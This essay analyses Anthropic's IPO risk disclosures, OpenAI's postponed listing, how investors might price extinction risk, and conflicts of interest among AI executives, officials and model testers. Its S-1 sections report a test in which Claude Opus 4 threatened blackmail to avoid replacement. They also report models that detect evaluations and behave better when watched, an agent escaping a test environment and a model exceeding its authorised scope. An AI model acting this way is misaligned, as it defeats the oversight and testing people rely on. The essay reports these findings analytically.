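Anthropic's starkest warning to investors was that AI systems without enough safeguards could pose existential risks. According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the company said this was particularly so if people misused or weaponised the systems, if the systems were copied, or if they could act with "a high degree of autonomy". The last condition describes the agents Anthropic sells, which customers pay for because they can carry out long tasks with little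 supervision.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic described decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release as judgement calls. The company did not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would recognise which abilities to restrict. It added that other labs might not take similar precautions, in which case Anthropic's precautions would not remove the danger.

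Anthropic wrote that models could resist being turned off, hide or manipulate information, and behave in ways "resembling blackmail". IBTimes UK notes that the blackmail passage concerns advanced future systems and doesn't allege that Claude acts this way now. Anthropic gives more detail in the system cards, or technical reports, that it publishes with each new model. The one for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described a fictional test in which the model learned that engineers planned to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the test's designers told it that its replacement shared its values.

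The difference in wording could matter in court. The federal appeals court that covers California has let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook for presenting a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened. Anthropic could answer that no real person was blackmailed in its test. Elsewhere in the filing, it mentioned real incidents, including a Chinese state-sponsored group's use of its coding tool against roughly 30 targets. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company also cited recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of the risks of AI acting on its own.

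The frankest passage is probably about testing. In the September draft, Anthropic wrote that models may detect when the company is evaluating them, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also wrote that a model can develop unexpected abilities during training, which the company might not discover until after a serious incident.

Suppose a lab runs 1,000 tests and the model misbehaves in five, a rate of 0.5%. If the model recognised 600 of these as tests and behaved well in all 600, it misbehaved in five of the other 400, a rate of 1.25%. It could then misbehave with real users two and a half times as often as the overall test results suggest. If it recognised all 1,000, the lab would learn very little even from a perfect score.

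Anthropic had reported the same difficulty in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model recognized many of the alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did. The company told investors essentially what it had told researchers on this subject, but in less detail.

### AI that builds AI

Anthropic already uses Claude to help develop its next models. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement when the AI's contribution sharply speeds up progress. In the October filing, Anthropic said a model could pass its flaws on to later models, where they would be "difficult to detect or remediate". It also said new models might arrive too fast for the company to evaluate them and put safeguards in place.

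Anthropic later amended the S-1 with a more specific warning. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the company told investors it might soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress". The company had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold, but it was still evaluating the data. It acknowledged that it had not always noticed immediately when development sped up. It also said it did not expect to be able to safely let Claude design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

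Anthropic warned investors that AI self-improvement, its main research method, may soon advance beyond its ability to control it, a warning few companies give. It also presented self-improvement as necessary to its business. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making self-improvement the core of the company's plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. An investor who wanted Anthropic to avoid the danger would therefore be asking it to give up what it regards as its best way to compete.

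### What Anthropic said about the cost of safety

Investors learned much less about how much profit Anthropic would give up for safety. In the September draft, the company said that safety work was "resource-intensive", that its returns were unclear, and that it competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. Wang and Soni found no figure for the company's safety spending. The 6% share of research computing mentioned earlier came from a separate announcement.

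Anthropic also wrote that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. It released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace. The release is compatible with his call if the company had finished its safety checks on that model, but a shareholder reading the passage would find it hard to predict when Anthropic would hold a model back.

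The company said it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI. If so, safety work eventually pays for itself and shareholders have no reason to object. A precaution that reduces sales and never makes up the loss is harder to justify to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation may lawfully choose such a precaution, and someone buying its shares might reasonably want to know how often they would.

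### Candour, understatement or boilerplate

Some readers saw the filing as extraordinarily frank. Wang and Soni wrote that few public companies, if any, had ever warned investors that their technology could cause human extinction. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argued that talking about existential risk had long carried little risk for Anthropic and helped its brand, but that the company could be held liable for such statements in a prospectus. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while acknowledging that safety might not keep up.

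Liability is a good reason to take the warnings seriously, but it mainly encourages companies to disclose more. A company can lose a lawsuit for leaving out a danger, but is unlikely to lose one for including a remote danger. The S-1 is strong evidence that Anthropic's lawyers thought the risk of losing control of AI was too serious to omit, but weak evidence of how likely Anthropic's leaders think a loss of control is.

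Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was less frank than it appears. He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as everyday engineering. In his view, the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible, so it played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

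The reported wording of Anthropic's S-1 supports him. In one passage the company attributed concern about existential risk to people "within our organization" and to outside researchers, regulators and others in the industry. Outside the filing, some people at Anthropic have given numerical estimates. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things go really badly, and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. None of the press reports on the S-1 quotes a comparable estimate from it.

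Amodei has also been more specific about timing than the quoted parts of Anthropic's filing. In September, according to Boston 25 News, he warned that within six to twelve months an AI system might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. The filing said that increasingly autonomous systems could take harmful actions "at scale without human intervention", but the passages reporters quoted gave no date. A lawyer would have good reason to remove a date, because a disappointed shareholder could quote the forecast if it hadn't come true by then.

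The economist Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Mowshowitz also calls most S-1 text repetitive boilerplate, though he thinks the parts that matter deserve close attention. That description fits the warnings about staff, competition and lawsuits, but it poorly fits the passages on models that recognise tests and on the self-improvement threshold, because lawyers couldn't have copied those from an ordinary software company's prospectus.

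Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the labs' calls for caution seemed designed to win over investors before the listings, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic does use safety to attract business customers, and in a letter at the front of the S-1 its founders presented the company as one created largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers. But Anthropic also volunteered that it can't fully test its own products, which a company that wanted only to advertise its caution would be unlikely to do.

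### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI also filed a confidential draft in June, the Los Angeles Times reports. In September, Altman rejected even a one-in-ten chance of extinction. That same month he ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety, according to Hindustan Times.

His reason is plausible, because a listed company that holds back a model has to explain the lost sales to shareholders every quarter, while a private company can hold one back more quietly. OpenAI's conduct that month also fits what he said. It paused training of its most capable systems after an agent escaped a secure test environment. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

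OpenAI also had financial reasons to wait. It was losing money heavily while Anthropic was close to breaking even on its operations, and shares in chip makers had fallen by 29% between late June and late July. A listing would have required OpenAI to publish audited accounts. Altman made his decision before the October announcement that the company's annualised revenue was lower than it had been reporting, but he may already have known the figures. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, so it didn't need to list immediately. Altman could have been sincere about safety and still have welcomed the delay for financial reasons.

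*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI now plans to list in 2027. Until it does, the public can't read what it would tell stock-market investors about catastrophic risk. OpenAI once advised private investors to think of their money as a donation, because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. That warning was about returns and didn't mention safety. If OpenAI's eventual S-1 describes extinction in nearly the same words as Anthropic's, the wording will look more like standard industry legal language than a sign of Anthropic's particular concern.

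### Anthropic's listing and Amodei's pledge

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 on 18 November and raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion IPO record SpaceX set in June. Trading began the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares briefly reached $114.99, but they gave up much of that gain by the close. The main US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows that day because of worries about AI.

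| Date | Share price | Compared with the $83 offer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% | CBS News |
| 19 November, close | Just over $97 | +17% | Stan |
| Three trading days later | About $78 | −6% | finanzen.at |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +28% | MarketBeat |
| 3 December, highest price that day | $123.18 | +48% | EconoTimes |

The later prices come from finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Now Trading as ANT* (2026), MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

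After the first trades, Amodei published a message that went further than the reported passages of the S-1. He said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. According to Hindustan Times, he also wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The founders hold a majority of the general vote, so public shareholders can't force him to break the promise or to keep it.

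Eleven days later Anthropic announced a delay to its next model. In an essay quoted in StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei said the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building the model, from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. The company also began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that the company might extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

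The six-week delay counts against Mowshowitz's conclusion from the S-1 that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Six weeks is significant when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Still, Anthropic could keep selling its existing models and use its computers for other work during the delay, and it had far more cash than it needed. Amodei's pledge would be harder to keep if a rival had a better model and Anthropic's shares were falling.

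He also called a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Amodei described the decision to delay as recent. If Anthropic made it before selling the shares, buyers could argue that it was material information. They would have trouble showing a loss, since the shares rose by nearly 16% on the day he announced it. The rise may not have been a response to the delay, which MarketBeat lists as bad news for the shares. MarketBeat points to two other explanations. An analyst had estimated that annualised revenue could reach $89 billion by December, and the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes, which obliges funds that track them to buy the stock.

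### Do investors price catastrophe?

It's tempting to conclude from the strong demand that investors read the warnings and didn't believe them. The price can't tell us that. Suppose a share will be worth V if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't, and p is the chance of extinction. Ignoring interest and other risks, the share is worth

price = (1 − p) × V

An investor who sees no chance of extinction pays $83 for a share they expect to be worth $83. One who puts the chance at 25% pays the same $83 if they expect the share to be worth about $111 should humanity survive. Very capable AI could raise both the chance of extinction and the share's value if humanity survives, so the same belief about the technology can make an investor more frightened and more willing to buy.

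The risk of extinction also gives investors little reason to choose one investment over another. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's bonds and shares would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Even cash would be useless to its owner then. Suppose an investor can spend $83 on either a share that will be worth $120 if humanity survives or a bond that will be worth $90. A 25% chance of extinction lowers their average values to $90 and $67.50, but the share is still the better buy. Widespread fear of extinction might push up interest rates by leading people to save less and spend more, but this would be hard to detect because so many other things move interest rates.

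A smaller disaster could make Anthropic's shares collapse while other investments kept their value. A serious cyberattack by one of its models, for example, might bring lawsuits that no insurer would cover. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It added that an accident at another lab could also hurt it by provoking a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that investors should worry about what misbehaving models mean for Anthropic's ability to grow. These risks probably lower the share price, though nobody can separate their effect from that of doubts about competition or the cost of data centres.

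The market's response to Amodei's September essay suggests that traders watch spending on AI. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies that includes many technology firms, lost more than $600 billion in the first two trading days after the essay appeared. Hindustan Times attributes the fall to fear that slower AI development would mean less spending on chips. Shares recovered after Amodei and Altman stressed that their companies would not invest less, and as traders grew enthusiastic about a new AI assistant from Meta.

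## Which conflicts of interest are on record, and what was done about them?

Company leaders, government advisers, heads of safety organisations and owners of testing companies have held stakes in AI companies that their judgements could affect. Ian Hogarth sold his shares before taking charge of Britain's AI safety taskforce, but most of the others relied on disclosure, recusal or an official waiver. None of the evidence below proves that a stake changed someone's decision, but it does show how hard that would be for an outsider to detect.

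### Sam Altman's outside companies

Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, but he has stakes in companies that sell to it or work with it. During Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of nine such companies. Altman's holdings in them were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*. The largest was $1.7 billion of Helion, which is trying to build a nuclear fusion plant. He also had $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. The size of a company's contract with OpenAI does not show how much Altman could gain from it. His stake in the chip maker Cerebras, which had a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, was only $3.2 million.

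Helion is the most serious case. A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Mint as *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*, found that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, which was running short of cash. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion in January 2025. If the court's figure for his stake was based on the earlier valuation, his shares would have been worth more than $10 billion at the new one.

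Some OpenAI employees doubted that Helion's technology would work. They avoided a Slack channel set up to discuss the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court. OpenAI refused to invest, which suggests that its safeguards had some effect. But it agreed to a deal that lets it buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion has cited that contract in talks with investors. Helion then sought to raise $250 million at a $15 billion valuation, in a round led by Thrive Capital, also a large investor in OpenAI. At that valuation, Altman's stake would be worth over $4.5 billion.

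Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion made their first agreement in 2024, and that he didn't sign it. He also testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and had vouched for it as a good deal, so everyone who did vote already knew his opinion. He left Helion's board in March 2026 but kept his shares. He said it was difficult to serve on both boards as the companies explored working together at scale.

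Musk's lawyer said that Altman also had an obvious conflict when he led talks over a 2024 content deal with Reddit. Altman's stake in Reddit was worth more than $600 million when the company went public that year. Altman answered that other people had been in the room, that the board was to approve any final terms, and that this was a standard corporate recusal. Many companies would call it a recusal only if he had also stayed out of the negotiations.

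Recusal inside OpenAI also can't stop outsiders from doing its chief executive a favour. Mint reports that Altman asked SoftBank to join Helion's January 2025 funding round while SoftBank was negotiating its $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive handled the Helion deal himself, which surprised some of his staff. He may have thought Helion was a good investment, but he also had a reason to please Altman.

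Axios reported in February 2024 that Altman legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which had raised $175 million from Microsoft and other outside investors to back young AI companies. OpenAI said the arrangement was meant to be temporary and that Altman had no financial interest in the fund. In March 2024, he gave up control to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, later said on a podcast that he hadn't told the board he owned the fund.

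### Who checks Altman

After Altman's return in 2023, OpenAI's new board created an audit committee to review possible conflicts and adopted a stricter policy on them, but it hasn't published the details. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman on 8 May asking for a briefing and for every conflict-of-interest policy OpenAI had used since 2015. The committee's chairman, James Comer, was also investigating whether people use money from nonprofits to inflate the value of start-ups. Wieder's *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

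Republican state attorneys general also asked the SEC to examine Altman's dealings. The Indian Express names ten states, while The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reports six. The attorneys general worried about pension funds and ordinary savers, who would own OpenAI automatically through index funds once it went public. Musk's suit, which accused Altman of self-dealing among other things, failed, according to Semafor's *AI industry’s tight-knit leadership class reinforced*.

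Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is one of the colleagues best placed to question Altman's deals. He also holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to the House Oversight Committee's letter.

A stock-market listing would reveal more, because the S-1 a company files before listing must describe its recent deals of more than $120,000 in which a director or senior executive has a material interest. OpenAI has postponed its listing, which delays the first document in which it would have to describe these deals or risk being sued.

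Altman now regrets having no shares in OpenAI. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called having none a "big trust-destroying thing". Brockman had urged him to take shares, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. Public companies usually pay executives partly in stock and bar them from large outside stakes, so that they get rich only if the company does well.

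Owning OpenAI stock, however, would have done little to reduce Altman's conflict of interest over Helion. Suppose OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million and Altman owned 30% of Helion. He would gain $30 million and, with no OpenAI shares, lose nothing. If he also owned 3.5% of OpenAI, about what Brockman's stake of nearly $30 billion came to at the March valuation, he would lose $3.5 million and still be $26.5 million ahead. The stock would also give him a new reason to release a profitable model early. Barring the outside stakes would address the Helion conflict directly.

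Altman's investments are also relevant to catastrophic risk, though less directly. Helion and Cerebras would probably sell less if AI companies slowed down. He has also borrowed against his start-up shares to invest in other companies, so a fall in the shares' value could hurt him more than it would an investor without debts. He told senators in 2023 that he did his job because he loved it, which may well be true, but he also had money at stake in how fast AI grew.

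### Demis Hassabis's stake in a rival

In May 2026, the Financial Times reported that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running Google DeepMind, had been an early personal investor in Anthropic. According to Constantin, the newspaper's sources knew about the investment. In a comment quoted with the story, the company praised former DeepMind employees for starting businesses but didn't address the Anthropic shares.

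Even a $100,000 investment in Anthropic's first round would have grown to about $100 million by the listing, based on the rough estimate used earlier for Tallinn.

Hassabis's stake in Anthropic gave him a reason to want it to do well. But Google's shareholders relied on him to compete with Anthropic, and governments asked his advice on rules that would affect both companies. He also had a say in how freely DeepMind shared research that rivals could use. Google had its own large stake in Anthropic and rented it computing power, so his interests and his employer's overlapped even though the companies were rivals. An owner of two competing labs may also be less keen on a reckless race between them, which could be good for safety.

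Hassabis has also invested in companies started by former colleagues, including Inflection AI and Ineffable Intelligence. An executive who does this can profit when good researchers leave, though he may only have been backing people he trusted. 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026) reports that he stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August to focus on his drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs.

### Government advisers with AI investments

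American law forbids most officials from working on a specific matter that could affect their own finances. The person who appointed an official can grant a waiver after deciding that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's work. David Sacks, a partner at the venture firm Craft Ventures, received two waivers in 2025, one for AI and one for cryptocurrency, while he was President Trump's adviser on both. He and Craft had already sold some holdings, including more than $200 million of cryptocurrency investments.

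The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. He dismissed the article as a "nothing burger", and his spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money. The count doesn't measure how much each stake was worth, and many of the AI-linked companies would probably have called themselves software companies a few years earlier. Even so, with that many stakes, he would have found it hard to avoid every decision that affected one of them.

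Sacks left the post in March 2026 after reaching the limit on his service. He was a special government employee, which let him keep private jobs but limited him to 130 days of government work a year, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. While he was in office, the government loosened limits on selling AI chips to China. He then became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and said he would keep helping with Trump's AI policy. His policies fit his investments, but they also fit the views he held before taking the job, and Trump would probably have chosen someone with similar views if Sacks had declined.

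The conflict-of-interest law doesn't apply to the president. Goddard (2026), in *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts*, relays a Washington Post report that Trump's family business had become closely involved in the AI boom while he resisted calls to slow it down. Unlike his recent predecessors, he has no blind trust, and he has continued to trade stocks in office. When asked about his finances, the White House has said that his children manage his assets in a trust, but that trust isn't blind because he can still know what it owns.

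In Britain, Ian Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares to take the government job described earlier. Kornaraki (2026) reports in *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια* that, by his own estimate, this cost him at least $10 million. The institute he went on to chair tests Anthropic's models, so if he had kept the shares, readers would have had reason to question every favourable result.

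Rishi Sunak, who appointed Hogarth while prime minister, is not reported to have held Anthropic shares. He became an adviser to the company in October 2025, fifteen months after leaving office. He said he would give his pay to charity, and Britain's watchdog on such appointments told him not to lobby the government for Anthropic. There is no sign that he had the job in mind when he was making AI policy. Still, a rule about shares doesn't cover this kind of conflict, which comes from a job an official might be offered later.

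Matt Clifford helped organise Britain's 2023 AI summit, wrote the government's plan for AI growth and advised the next prime minister, Keir Starmer, until 2025, when he left for family reasons. He also co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in new technology companies. Constantin notes that Hassabis is one of its backers. Clifford therefore advised ministers on a policy that affected his firm's investments and one of its backers. Britain's technology industry is small, and a government that ruled out everyone with such ties would have few experienced people to ask. It is not clear whether Clifford had to sell any investments or stay out of any decisions.

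### Safety organisations

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that was later vetoed. He also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing and protecting AI models. The bill would have made large developers hire outside auditors, and in July 2024 its opponents accused him of trying to create customers for his company.

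Hendrycks replied that he would give up his shares to make his motives clear, and challenged the bill's opponents in venture capital to do the same. He had warned about AI risk for years before he helped start Gray Swan, so the shares can't explain why he was worried. They might have affected which remedy he preferred, since auditing is only one of several things a safety law could require. He gave them up before legislators voted on the bill, which removed that reason for doubt.

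Another Gray Swan co-founder, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and later became chair of its safety committee, which can halt a release. Gray Swan's business includes testing frontier models. If Kolter still has a stake in the company, he could profit when AI labs buy more outside testing, though this would give him more reason to be cautious about releases than to rush them.

Open Philanthropy had family and career ties to Anthropic's founders before they started the company. When it announced its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, whom he later married and who became Anthropic's president. Luke Muehlhauser worked on Open Philanthropy's AI grants while he sat on Anthropic's board.

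Karnofsky told readers of his blog that he stood to gain from his wife's Anthropic shares. He left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic early the next year. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, reportedly moved his Anthropic stake, then worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit in 2025. He would no longer profit personally from the stake, though a higher share price would still give the nonprofit more to spend.

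Researchers who depended on Open Philanthropy's money were the most exposed to this conflict. A researcher who wanted another grant might have hesitated to criticize Anthropic, which was run by the wife of Open Philanthropy's head, even if Karnofsky would have welcomed the criticism. Someone could check this by comparing what the same researchers wrote about Anthropic before and after they received a grant, though criticism they decided not to write would be harder to find.

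The ties also have an innocent explanation. Few people worked on catastrophic risk from AI in 2017, and most of them knew one another. A funder with no friends in the field might have had trouble telling good projects from bad ones.

### Companies that test the models

LMArena runs a public ranking of AI models, in which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It began as a university project and raised $100 million in May 2025 in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office, with Lightspeed also taking part. Andreessen Horowitz owns part of OpenAI and Lightspeed owns part of Anthropic, so two of LMArena's investors also have stakes in labs whose models it ranks.

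*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study led by researchers at Cohere, found that LMArena's ranking favoured large companies. Cohere is itself a lab whose models LMArena ranks. LMArena let some developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and random error moved each score by about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena replied that any developer could submit more models and that those who submitted fewer weren't being treated unfairly.

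The venture investors probably didn't cause this, because the researchers collected their data before the May 2025 round. LMArena had reason enough to give large labs what they wanted, because it needed them to submit their models. The Cohere researchers had their own interest in finding the ranking unfair, but they published their evidence, and others could check it.

Irregular, an Israeli company, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have used it. Sequoia and Redpoint led an $80 million investment in the company, announced in September 2025. Sequoia also owns part of both labs, so an alarming result from Irregular could delay a release and cost Sequoia money. But Sequoia would lose too if Irregular became known for missing dangers, and there is no public evidence that Sequoia has tried to influence a test.

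The fees that labs pay testers seem a bigger worry than Sequoia's stake in Irregular. A lab that dislikes a tester's results can hire someone else next time, whereas Sequoia would have to persuade Irregular's staff to risk their reputations to help another company it has invested in.

| Who | Stake | Role | Safeguard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Over $2bn in nine companies that dealt with OpenAI | Runs OpenAI | Recusal; unpublished board policy | OpenAI refused to invest in Helion but agreed to a power deal |
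| Demis Hassabis | Early Anthropic shares | Ran Google DeepMind | Unclear | Became public through unnamed sources |
| David Sacks | Craft Ventures; many holdings tied to AI | White House adviser | Some sales; two waivers | Left in March 2026, then co-chaired a science council |
| Ian Hogarth | Anthropic shares | Led Britain's AI taskforce | Sale | Lost a gain he puts at $10m or more |
| Matt Clifford | Entrepreneur First | Advised two British prime ministers | Unclear | Left in 2025 |
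| Dan Hendrycks | Gray Swan shares | Campaigned for SB 1047 | Gave up the shares | Governor vetoed the bill |
| Holden Karnofsky | Wife's Anthropic shares | Ran Open Philanthropy | Disclosure | Left in 2024 and joined Anthropic |
| LMArena | Part-owned by investors in OpenAI and Anthropic | Ranks models | Publishes its methods and some data | Accused of favouring large labs |
| Irregular | Part-owned by Sequoia | Tests models for labs | Unclear | No public evidence of interference |

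### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it lets everyone keep their shares. It is supposed to help people discount advice from someone with a conflict of interest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* with 147 students, some of whom advised others on the value of coins in jars.

Some students guessed how much money each jar contained and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw the jars only briefly and from a distance. Others acted as advisers, who could study the jars closely and then suggest a value. In one of three groups, advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the guess was high, and the guessers learned this in only one of those groups.

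| How advisers earned more | Did guessers know? | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Yes | About $16.50 |
| High guesses | No | About $20 |
| High guesses | Yes | About $24 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by about another $4. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by only about $2.70 more than uninformed guessers did, so they earned less than the uninformed guessers, while their advisers earned more.

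Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, or they may feel free to be biased once they have given a warning. Both could apply to an investor who writes about AI policy above a notice that his firm owns AI companies. Readers of such a notice also have a harder job than the students, because they have to guess how far a stake has moved an opinion about the chance of extinction, and they can't check that chance by counting, as one could with the contents of the jar.

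But the students were strangers who would never deal with each other again. Altman and Hassabis have reputations to lose, and journalists and rivals can contradict them in public. The advisers in the experiment also couldn't refuse the payment that caused the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (2014), by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, found that having to disclose conflicts makes advisers more likely to avoid them when they can. An executive who knows that a public register will list every outside stake may decide against buying some. If so, a disclosure rule would do the most good when it comes before the investment. Altman first bought Helion shares more than a decade ago, so a new rule would come too late to deter that first purchase.

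Disclosure also helps people who can act on a conflict of interest, not just discount the advice it might affect. Once Comer's committee knew about Helion, it could demand documents. OpenAI's board needs to know what Altman owns to decide whether he should stay out of a negotiation.

### Recusal, sale and blind trusts

Recusal works best for someone who has one or two stakes and whose job consists of separate decisions. A director who owns part of a chip maker can leave the room when the board discusses chips. Recusal works badly for a chief executive who invests in hundreds of start-ups, and worse for anyone deciding how fast AI should advance, because the pace affects almost every technology investment. Sacks, for example, couldn't have recused himself from AI policy and still been the AI adviser.

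Recusal means little unless the person stays out from the first conversation and somebody else proposes the deal. A public log could show which decisions a director or official stayed out of, and when. OpenAI could publish one without giving away commercial secrets, since an entry such as "Altman took no part in discussions with Helion" reveals very little.

Selling the stake removes the financial motive, which is why Hogarth's case looks the cleanest. But selling can be expensive, so the government may lose people who know the industry, or get only those rich enough to accept the expense. American law reduces that expense by letting many officials postpone the tax on shares they have to sell, but it excludes special government employees such as Sacks.

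Private shares can also be hard to sell, as Leopold Aschenbrenner found when he tried to sell his fund's Anthropic stake. An official who can't sell in time could instead promise any later gain to charity. That would remove the personal profit, but a charity the official favours would still gain if the share price rose.

A blind trust suits someone with a varied portfolio of listed shares. An independent trustee buys and sells without telling the owner, who eventually no longer knows which decisions would be profitable. This would work for the stocks Trump trades, but it wouldn't have worked well for Altman's Helion stake, because he would have known the trust still held it until the trustee found a buyer. For this reason, American rules still require officials to avoid matters that affect the assets they put into a blind trust until the trustee has disposed of them.

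None of these remedies addresses conflicts that come from friendship, marriage or a belief someone has defended for years. Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic's first round, partly because he expected the shares to bias him. He avoided the financial motive but still had his opinions. Aschenbrenner also had strong opinions, and his fund gave him a financial stake in them.

### Who pays the tester

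Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when a company pays for tests of its own product. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that assembles medical evidence. Each paper compared manufacturer-funded drug or device studies with studies that had other funding.

Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions matched their own results less often.

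Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly, and did better on blinding. The difference in results probably comes from choices that those checks miss, such as comparing a drug with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Some of it may be harmless, because companies know their own drugs and may pay for large trials only when they expect success. The review compared existing studies rather than assigning sponsors at random, so it can't separate these explanations.

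AI labs make the same choices. A lab decides which version of a model outsiders may test, for how many days, with which safeguards on, and whether they can publish without permission. A tester could do careful work under those conditions and still produce a reassuring report about the wrong questions. I therefore expect an effect in the same direction as the Cochrane result, but not of the same size. It could be larger, because AI testing has no equivalent of the drug regulator, which sees trial data before a product goes on sale. On the other hand, labs publish some very unflattering results about their own models, as Anthropic did with the blackmail test.

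An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that changing who pays can help. Plants there had always chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a trial run with the state regulator at 473 plants. For some of them, the regulator picked the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and sent people to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

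A government could do something similar by charging labs a levy and assigning testers from an approved list. The Gujarat trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether a central fund would work without the repeat measurements. Repeat measurements of chimney soot are easy, but two competent teams can disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and neither can check the answer by trying it.

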